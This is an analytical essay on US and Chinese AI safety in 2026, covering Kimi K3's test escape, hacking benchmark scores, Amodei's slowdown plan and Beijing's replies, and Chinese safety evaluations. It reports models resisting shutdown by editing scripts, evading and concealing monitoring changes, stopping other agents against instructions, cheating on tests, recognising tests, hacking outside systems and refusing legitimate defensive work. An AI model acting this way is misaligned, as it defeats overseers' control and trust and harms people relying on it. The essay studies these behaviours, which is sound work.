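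Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, drew two conclusions. The first was that Kimi K3 lacks internal guardrails that would have stopped it from taking the shortcut. To show that American models are better in this respect, Frontier would have had to test some in the same leaky sandbox, and press accounts don't mention it doing so. Other evidence suggests that American models might have taken the shortcut too. In 2025 CAISI caught GPT-5 looking up solutions online and called it cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat, and GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 12.6 per cent of its tests, by Axios' account. Frontier's researchers expected other strong models to find such shortcuts, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*.

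Singer also concluded that the missing guardrails make Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". The test was little evidence of this, because finding published answers takes no hacking skill. Two governments had already measured the model's hacking skill directly.

### What a score of 32 per cent means

AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model's release. The assessment's main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, and measures how far a model gets in turning each one into a working attack.

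Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, as Shen reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). It never achieved the most severe outcome, which would let an attacker take over the target, while the best models managed this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers also set the models loose on a simulated company network, an exercise of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours:

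| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Steps completed in the network attack, on average | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

NIST described the results as preliminary. Its graph of Chinese and American models over time rests, for Kimi K3, on ExploitBench alone.

Chinese and American readers could both take comfort from the 32 per cent. Six days before the assessment, Axios (2026) had run the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. An American official could point to the 44-point gap as proof that the lead still existed. NIST made no such claim in the assessment, but Lutnick had made a similar one in 2025, when he said that American AI "dominates" after tests that included hacking. The reasoning has some merit, because hacking well takes programming and reasoning skills that are useful elsewhere, and defenders need those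 skills to find flaws before attackers do. An official who trusts American companies to control access would count the ability as a national asset.

Yet a higher score also means a greater capacity for harm, which is how National Business Daily interpreted the figures. Its full headline also said that Chinese models were far less able to attack than American ones. Wang Tiezhen, formerly of Hugging Face, told the newspaper that Kimi K3 had shown no attacking behaviour in Frontier's test.

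Neither reading is enough to judge the danger, which also depends on who can use the model and whether it refuses. AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to see the most they could do, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, and anyone can now download it. A criminal could therefore get roughly the 32.2 per cent performance, but would have to get past the American companies' protections to get the 76.2 per cent.

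Repeated attempts also narrow the gap. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten tries, and the best closed models did so in six or seven. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ each time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each try succeeds with probability $p = 0.6$, three tries give a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. With $p = 0.1$, it takes 22 tries to reach 90 per cent. An attacker who runs the model privately can keep trying, because no company is watching that could close the account. The estimate of $p = 0.1$ is very rough, because one success in ten could easily be luck. The simulated network also had no defenders, and a real company might notice the first failed attempt.

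### Who got the blame

| Case | Who disclosed it | Outcome | Where the blame fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face | The models, the company and the lack of regulation |
| Anthropic, four cases | Anthropic | Access to outside systems, with data taken and deleted in one case | The test set-up at first, later the models as well |
| Meta | Meta | Internet access and an outside company hacked | The model |
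| AISI's own tests | AISI | Failed attempts against real people and organisations | The models and the testers |
| Kimi K3 | Frontier Security | Answers read on GitHub | The model, according to Frontier; the test set-up, according to AISI |

English-language headlines about American models usually named the company, as in "OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup" (Fatimah, DW, 2026) and "Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing" (Axios, 2026). Headlines about Kimi K3 usually put its nationality first, as in "Chinese AI model breaks through constraints" (Semafor, 2026) and "Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment" (Engadget). No comparable headline began with "American AI model", although the American incidents were much more serious.

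Editors had an innocent reason for this. Most readers have heard of OpenAI and few have heard of Moonshot, so "Chinese" is more informative than the company's name. The articles were also fairer than their headlines. Most mentioned that the American models had hacked outside organisations and that Kimi K3 had not. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) added that "the point is not that Kimi is uniquely reckless" and put much of the blame on badly built tests. One headline, *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China’s Kimi Broke Out* (2026), even favoured the Chinese model, and went on to say that it "Just Used GitHub".

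National Business Daily began its headline with the model's name rather than the country's, much as American outlets did with Claude. It then asked whether the incident was *shikong*, the term Jiang and Xi had used for loss of control, or a flaw in the test, and the article leaned towards the second explanation.

American politicians disagreed about the OpenAI case, but their responses were all aimed at American companies or American law. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, blamed the lack of "real regulations" and asked for international cooperation and mandatory testing. He and Doris Matsui led 29 House members who demanded an explanation from OpenAI, and 22 members wrote to Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause developing new models. A Democrat and a Republican proposed a bill with accredited outside auditors, according to Ted Lieu's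 office, and Alabama opened an investigation.

The White House said less about the OpenAI agent. An official told Reuters that Kratsios, the White House science director, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Rozen, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). Kratsios said much more about Moonshot, which he accused of copying Anthropic's Fable 5.

On 29 July, a reporter asked President Trump about controls on AI after the OpenAI escape. Trump said his administration was looking at controls, then brought up China himself, saying "China has virtually no controls", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*. He did not want to restrict American companies so much that "we come in second to China". He was asked about an American accident and gave China as a reason for caution about American rules. China does regulate AI,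 though its rules place few requirements on the models themselves. Even if Trump had been right, Chinese carelessness had nothing to do with an American company's models breaking into Hugging Face.

The administration's policy on open-weight models is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about Kimi K3. In August the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the US government wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI. The White House had excluded open-weight models from its voluntary security testing, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). An American model as open as Kimi K3 could therefore reach the public without that testing.

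China's Ministry of State Security wrote about the OpenAI case in an article that Sinocism, a newsletter on China, published in translation. The article warned readers that their phones and computers "may be the next target". It presented the escape mainly as a danger of increasingly autonomous AI and acknowledged that the testers had deliberately turned off some safety restrictions. Its treatment was milder than that of Global Times, which used American disclosures as evidence against America's AI race.

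The ministry also showed some national pride. It said that American models had been "simply unable" to analyse the attack and that the testers had to switch to a Chinese open-source model. In fact, Hugging Face, the victim, made the switch, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 helped. The American models had declined the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue. American safeguards that CAISI counts as a strength therefore hindered a company under attack, and the ministry described this as a lack of ability.

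Press accounts of the Kimi K3 test quote no American or Chinese official, perhaps only because the incident was minor. Both governments' remarks are about American accidents, so this comparison of officials' reactions covers only those.

### Unequal disclosure

The number of reported incidents can't show which country's developers are more careful, because a company that never searches for incidents will have none to report. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported containment failures, KQED, a California broadcaster, noted that silence from other developers, including Chinese ones, did not mean they had none. Meta soon reported its own. Even a company that searches can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth case, which came to light only when the company was gathering records for METR.

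The evidence also became public in different ways. Most of the American cases came from companies' internal tests of powerful models with the protections off, while the Chinese case came from an outsider testing a model that anyone can download. Outsiders can examine Kimi K3 more freely than an unreleased OpenAI model, but Moonshot's technical report is their only source on what happened inside the company before the release.

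The cases weaken the idea that a model's nationality is a good guide to this danger. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that the models in the OpenAI case ran on American chips in an American data centre for an American company. Neither a ban on Chinese models nor Xi's proposals for international cooperation would have prevented the escape. The government's voluntary review before release would not have prevented it either, because the escape happened during internal testing. Chatham House argues that the US and Chinese governments concentrate on who may have AI and pay too little attention to what the models do.

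A fairer comparison would give the Chinese and American models the same test. Anthropic has built a deliberately misconfigured exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer Claude models misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time in Anthropic's tests of this kind. Kimi K3's weights are public, so someone could run the same exercise on it, with the same instructions and no access to the real internet.

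## Beijing's answer to the September 2026 call for a slowdown

Anthropic was one of the companies involved in that summer's accidents, which helped persuade its head, Dario Amodei, that the whole industry was moving too fast. On Saturday 12 September 2026, he published an essay asking AI developers to slow down and Washington to keep China from taking the lead. By Monday evening, his competitors, President Trump, Chinese state media and China's Foreign Ministry had all responded.

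### What Amodei asked for

In 2023, Amodei saw little use in a slowdown because he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI systems doing more of the building of their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thought this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

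The other reason was the OpenAI case, in which agents attacked targets without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation for this. His more modest point, that the incident was not just one company's failure, has better evidence, including Anthropic's own four cases.

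He wanted companies to keep training models but to take enough time to make them safe. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
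3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what other companies did. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

The third step is mostly about China. ABC News quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", but also his view that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, since a company that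 cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them abroad.

It may seem odd to ask for China's cooperation and for limits on its chips in the same essay. The two requests fit together if we think of the American lead as time that American developers can spend. Suppose they lead by $L$ months, then delay their models by $a$ months while Chinese developers delay theirs by $c$ months. The new lead is

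$$L' = L - a + c$$

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. A one-year delay by American developers alone would leave them about four months behind, while the same delay by both sides would preserve the American lead. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, so on these figures he needed either China's agreement or a much longer lead. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic had proposed in May is about as long as the extra time he wanted.

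This arithmetic is crude, because a country can lead in hacking and trail in something else. But it shows why Amodei could promise a slowdown "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and why China would dislike that promise. If both countries delayed equally, China would remain as far behind as before, and chip controls could widen the gap in the meantime. China would catch up only if American developers delayed for longer than Chinese ones, which Amodei's condition rules out.

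### The American reactions

Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that by Saturday night the heads of three competitors had publicly agreed with Amodei: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter. Two days earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed a slowdown.

A company gives up very little by offering public support of this kind. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree on. So the second and third steps depended on Washington.

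Trump rejected the idea the next day, Sunday 13 September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that on Monday he called the efforts to involve his administration part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

Trump did not address Amodei's argument that a lead could allow a slowdown. He treated the lead as the goal and any delay as a waste of it. The White House later moved closer to Amodei's position on one point. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators.

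Other Americans distrusted Anthropic as the source of the call. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just made a profit for two quarters in a row. Karpf asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

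This objection has the same structure as Beijing's. If all American companies slow down equally, the leader stays ahead, and in September 2026 the leader was Anthropic. The objection is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic set the speed, but it is not evidence of whether the speed is too high.

### The Chinese responses

The essay reached Beijing at the end of a week of tension with Washington over AI. On 9 September, Hu Xijin, a commentator and former editor of Global Times, listed the week's events. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said twice at one event that nothing else would matter if China won in AI. Three American security agencies had published their joint advisory on distillation. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, had called private Chinese companies in AI, chips and biotechnology legitimate targets for espionage. Hu also described a CNAS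 report from the previous week as urging Washington to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China was about to reach human-level AI first, though he conceded that a think tank does not make policy.

Amodei was responsible for none of this, but a Chinese reader who had followed the week's news could easily have taken his essay as more of the same.

Global Times published its reply in Chinese on Sunday, under a headline accusing America's "tech right" of bringing out a Cold War script. It said the essay looked like a sensible appeal about global safety but was full of clauses for containing China. Global Times said Amodei wanted first to widen the gap by strangling China's supply of technology, and only then to seek conditional talks about slowing down together. The measures it listed were the ban on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on distillation, and protection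 of model weights against theft and hacking.

The Global Times commentary summarizes the China section quite well, except that Amodei did not insist on a strict order. It leaves out the rest of the plan, including the evaluators inside American companies and the limits those companies would accept on their own speed. Two weeks earlier, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian had demanded proof that American companies face safety and audit rules. Global Times ignored Amodei's first step, which partly answered that demand.

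The English edition called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Amodei had made that charge easier to make by comparing talks with China to the strategic arms limitation talks of the Cold War, as Radio France Internationale's Chinese service reported. But in those talks Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on weapons that threatened both, so the comparison is at least as much about agreement as about hostility.

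The Foreign Ministry's response was briefer and calmer. On Monday 14 September, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that no one gains from fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition". He also said that AI matters to the well-being of all humanity and that all parties should "jointly promote the open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua. Some headlines, such as The Next Web's, said "Beijing" had called the plan a Cold War script. That phrase came from the newspaper, and Guo did not use it in the remarks that Xinhua and ABC News reported.

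A senior Chinese security official had also published an essay on Sunday accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to Associated Press. He was probably the head of the Ministry of State Security, who wrote in a recent article that he wanted to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks, according to ABC News. If so, one of China's most powerful security officials complained about American dominance and asked for stronger precautions in the same piece.

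### What Beijing rejected and what it accepted

Guo and Global Times objected to much the same things, but the newspaper was more open about the danger.

| Amodei's claim | Foreign Ministry (Guo) | Global Times, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| AI could escape human control | Did not say | Agreed, and called it a problem for all humanity |
| Development should slow down | Did not say, but called for joint development | Called a slowdown that excludes China meaningless |
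| A Chinese lead would be dangerous | Called such talk fearmongering | Treated it as a pretext for containment |
| Washington should restrict chips | Objected to confrontation in general | Rejected it |
| The two countries must cooperate | Agreed in general terms | Agreed, but not while America contains China |

The first row matters most for the danger that both governments say they share. Global Times wrote that the rapid development of AI "has indeed" brought safety risks, ethical hazards and a crisis of technology out of control (*shikong*). Trump more or less dismissed the danger when he said that the things critics warned about would not happen, so Global Times was closer than he was to Amodei's view that the risk is real.

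It even used loss of control as an argument against him, saying that China supplies so much of the world's AI that cutting it off would make mistakes more expensive and raise that risk. It did not explain how. Plausibly, developers in two separated industries would not hear about each other's accidents, so each would have to repeat them. But chip controls do not prevent governments from sharing accident reports, so this is a better argument against breaking off all contact than against the controls.

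Guo's silence is harder to interpret, because a spokesperson who gives a short answer at a daily briefing does not necessarily accept whatever the answer leaves out. Xi Jinping's July speech, which called for preventing loss of control, is much better evidence that Beijing takes the danger seriously.

No Chinese response that weekend proposed a slowdown on different terms. Guo asked for development that is open and inclusive, and Global Times complained that China was being shut out, but neither named a limit that Chinese developers would accept if Washington dropped its controls. We know that Beijing disliked these terms, but we don't know whether it would have agreed to better ones.

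Hu Xijin gave a harsher interpretation the same Sunday. He believed that Amodei had run into AI he could not handle, which was growing self-aware and showing signs of betraying people. But he thought this was largely an American problem. He wrote that American companies were training an ever larger brain without a body, by which he meant the electricity, factories and everyday uses that Chinese AI has. He compared the result to a narcissist who stays at home with nothing to do and starts making trouble.

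Hu's account is probably wrong about the cause. The agents in the OpenAI case caused harm by pursuing their assigned task too single-mindedly. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had warned of similar behaviour in its own technical report. If Chinese readers believe Hu, they will see loss of control as a reason to feel superior to the Americans rather than to check Chinese models.

### The case for keeping a margin

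Amodei's case for an American lead would hold even if Americans were no more responsible than Chinese people. A developer with a rival a few weeks behind will hesitate to spend three months on extra tests, while one with a year's lead has time for them. If the rival is an autocracy, losing the lead also means that the most powerful AI belongs to a government that no court or election can restrain. Chip controls work without trust because Washington can enforce them by itself, while nobody yet has a good way to verify a promise to train models more slowly.

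Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression. But he says that Amodei asserts the grave danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. In Bauschard's view, Amodei would have to specify which abilities China would lead in, by how much, and for how long. He would also have to explain how a small advantage in models turns into military domination when energy, manufacturing, minerals and alliances also count, and consider how China might react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

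Bauschard's best question is why we should assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else. Amodei warns in the same essay that AI systems may escape control, and an American lead would be little comfort if they did. He can answer that the lead is meant to provide time to solve this problem. That is a fair answer if someone uses the time that way, but Trump's reaction was a poor sign. A president who wants to stay ahead no matter what could use every month gained through chip controls to extend the lead.

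The controls may also gain less time than Amodei hopes. Hu argued that Chinese companies had learned from shortages to match American models with fewer chips and cleverer designs. He exaggerated, since CAISI found a gap of several months, but efficiency gains of this kind are real. They do not make the controls useless, because a company that can do well with few chips could do better with many.

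The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu expressed a Chinese version of Amodei's fear in a personal blog post on 13 September, which spread widely and which Zhang translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu expected AI to match or surpass him at his own specialist programming within a year. He thought delaying his company's work would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI to everyone cheaply, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it.

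Liu was speaking for himself, not for DeepSeek, but his reasoning is almost the same as Amodei's. Both think the race is dangerous and fear what the other side would do if it won, and both are still building AI.

### The case against a locked-in advantage

Beijing's argument is reasonable even without the talk of hegemony. Under Amodei's plan, China would have to slow down while it is behind and accept chip controls whose stated purpose is to keep it behind. Even a Chinese leader who was very afraid of losing control of AI could refuse, because China would depend on American restraint for as long as the deal lasted. China might then try harder to make its own chips and hide its progress, which would make later verification more difficult.

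Speaking to ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if Washington wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting Chinese access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and should trade that threat for a slowdown on both sides. His proposal gives chip controls a different purpose from Amodei's. The threat works as a bargaining tool only if Washington is willing to give it up in return, because China gains nothing by agreeing to slow down if the controls will stay whatever it does.

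An unequal agreement need not fail. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and asked the rest to go without them, and almost every country in the world has joined it. The others received benefits in exchange, including help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. But most of the countries that agreed to go without nuclear weapons were not competing with the United States for first place. The arms talks that Amodei mentioned are a closer parallel. They began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. Washington and its allies kept restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout those talks, so a country can contain a rival and negotiate with it at the same time. But the Soviet case suggests that a rival is readier to accept limits once it is no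 longer far behind.

The two governments can cooperate in smaller ways, such as warning each other about a dangerous incident, without settling who should lead. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in working with China on AI safety even if it does not trust China, share its best models or slow down. A warning system would do much less than Amodei wanted, because it would not give anyone more time to make models safe.

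Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua University scholar who had criticised the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, argued more subtly than Global Times that calls for regulation and calls for advantage have become hard to tell apart. On this view, even if Amodei is completely sincere, a Chinese official would have trouble knowing it, because a ban on chip sales looks the same whether its advocate fears an AI catastrophe or Chinese competition.

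Amodei's motives are clearer in some of his proposals than in others. Evaluators inside Anthropic reduce the company's privacy and perhaps slow it down, and they don't affect China, so they are decent evidence of real concern about safety. Chip controls serve both safety and American advantage, so they are weak evidence of either motive. Sun's point also applies to Beijing. Chinese officials ask for open and inclusive AI at a time when Chinese companies lead in cheap open-weight models, and they ask for shared governance while objecting to the chip controls that hold those companies back. Beijing would be more convincing if it asked for something that constrained China, such as outside evaluators at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

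Amodei kept the same terms in his second essay, published on 30 November, where he restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing had announced after their September summit.

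Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, thought this relied too little on China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it was serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate.

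Such a pause would largely meet Xinhua's demand that the front-runner slow down first. It would also risk the lead that Amodei wants to protect, though Lifland would limit that risk by resuming development if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. In that case, he too would look for ways to slow China down.

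## What critics and testers inside each country say

Amodei and his Chinese critics argued mostly about motives. Tests and criticism from inside each country are better evidence of whether the charges are true, because a researcher in Beijing is unlikely to exaggerate a Chinese model's faults to please the US government.

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published an 87-page report on V4.1 Flash-1017, then DeepSeek's latest model. AsiaOne noted that public assessments like this are unusual in China. Fangcun said the model was the most popular on OpenRouter in the week after its release on 17 October.

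Fangcun said that DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or special access. Fangcun reached the model through the same public service as any customer and ran 34 evaluations, five of which it had designed itself. It wanted to know whether the model would go beyond a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people.

### Resisting shutdown

One of the tests is directly relevant to loss of control. Fangcun gave the model maths questions on a simulated computer, where it could edit the script that was due to end its session, according to *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a web-hosting company's blog. The model disabled the script in 39 per cent of runs when it was only warned that shutdown was coming, but in about 2 per cent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

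Blanco also gives the lower figure as 2.56 per cent, which matches one run in 39 or two in 78, so the samples may have been small. Even so, luck is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The difference suggests that the model resisted shutdown because it had questions left to answer and had not been told that stopping mattered more, rather than for its own sake. Fangcun's researchers similarly wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". An operator can add the missing instruction, but only if they think of it beforehand. Even a rate of 2 per cent is high for a model that people run so often.

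In a longer task, the model similarly stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions told it not to interfere. According to Blanco, it also changed a setting to get around monitoring and later changed it back, so anyone who checked the computer afterwards would have found nothing wrong. That looks like concealment, though restoring a setting after use can also be routine cleanup. Either way, an overseer would need a record of what the agent did during the task. Fangcun also found that the model could follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. This is closer to misuse or hijacking, because the deceit starts with whoever wrote the instructions.

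V4.1 Flash-1017 did better than DeepSeek's earlier V4 models in several tests, including some on blackmail and on access to dangerous tools. Blanco adds that its results were close to those of leading American models, namely OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but gives no scores for those models. A company blog is a weak source for such an important comparison.

### The assessment that DeepSeek paid for

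DeepSeek didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about Fangcun's findings. It had, however, commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to study another of its models. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out on 26 November. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia tested the model with and without additional guardrails and compared it with its April predecessor, two Chinese rivals (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and GPT-5.6 Sol.

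Without guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of relevant cases, very close to Fangcun's figure for the other model. With guardrails, which people who download the weights must add themselves, it did so in 12 per cent.

Concordia also found that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, V4 Pro shows some of the tendency that loss of control requires but little of the ability.

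Concordia's results on safeguards support part of CAISI's case. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18 to 47 points. FAR.AI had warned in *Security Stress Test* that people with little skill could reuse one fixed jailbreak on V4 Pro for many harmful requests.

But V4 Pro was much safer than its predecessor, and with guardrails it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Its dangerous abilities trailed those of the best closed and open models in all five areas Concordia examined: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. For example, it could help someone find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Concordia points out that a less capable model can still be risky to release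 if its safeguards are easy to defeat.

The number in the model's name indicates a version from 13 August, so users had the model for about three months before they could read the assessment.

Concordia and Fangcun both warned that the models often seemed to recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that ranges from chat to robot control, found that V4.1 Flash's written reasoning mentioned or implied a test in 39 per cent of 660 hazardous episodes. (The match with Fangcun's 39 per cent is a coincidence.) The rate was still 31 per cent in harmless episodes, so a hazard was not the only trigger.

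Other Chinese models also do this. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 with a version of an Anthropic test. The model recognised the scenario and adjusted its answers in 60 per cent of cases. American developers have noticed the same behaviour in their own models.

It's unclear which way this distorts the shutdown results. The 39 and 40 per cent figures are too low if a model that recognises a test behaves better than usual, and too high if it treats the shutdown script as part of a puzzle.

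Concordia also saw V4 Pro search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problems. Testers had caught both Kimi K3 and GPT-5 looking up answers, so this fault, too, appears in models from both countries.

### What the companies publish

The leading American companies usually publish a system card with a major model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the one for GPT-5. OpenAI ran its final safety tests on the version it released and classed the model's biological and chemical abilities as "High" under its own risk framework. The tests covered the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to its release, and the ability to fix errors in laboratory work. The questions in one test are unpublished, so outsiders can't repeat it.

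Chinese developers have published much less. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently Chinese, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Counting releases probably makes the record look worse than counting companies would, because a developer may release many small variants and report only on the main model.

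Several Chinese companies did more in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of the most serious risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu (Z.ai) carried out security reviews of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed, though it may also have had commercial reasons.

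The fullest comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, graded nine companies. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the summer's test escapes and the autumn's Chinese disclosures.

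| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | C- | F | D |
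| xAI | US | F | D- | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74 on a grade-point scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. But Anthropic and xAI, both American, are 2.01 points apart, almost twice the gap between the national averages. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one".

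Existential safety is the part of the index most closely related to loss of control. It covers a company's strategy for very powerful AI, its monitoring and control of its own systems, and its safety research. All three Chinese companies failed, but so did Meta and xAI, and no company scored above a D+.

The index partly rewards openness for its own sake. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether a company answers the institute's survey. Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered it. Others concern the G7's reporting scheme and the European Union's code of practice, which a Chinese company has less reason to join. In the current harms category, which includes scores on public benchmarks for safety, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI.

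A company with a low grade for disclosure may still have had its models tested, and the unpublished results could be good or bad. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The remaining two presumably did worse. ChinAI notes that CAICT's tests have found high risks but that most of the reported results are anonymous. CAICT therefore knows which of the models it tested have the worst problems, but their users may not.

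Disclosure also doesn't prove that a model is safe. Anthropic has the best grade for information sharing, yet its checks before release missed the recklessness that its models showed in the test escapes. Dong, the Tsinghua analyst, wants safety assessments to rest on tests that third parties can repeat, and on tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. A system card doesn't meet this standard when outsiders can't rerun the tests. Open weights partly meet it even if the developer publishes nothing else, because anyone can test the model, as FAR.AI and CAISI did.

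### Official concern in China

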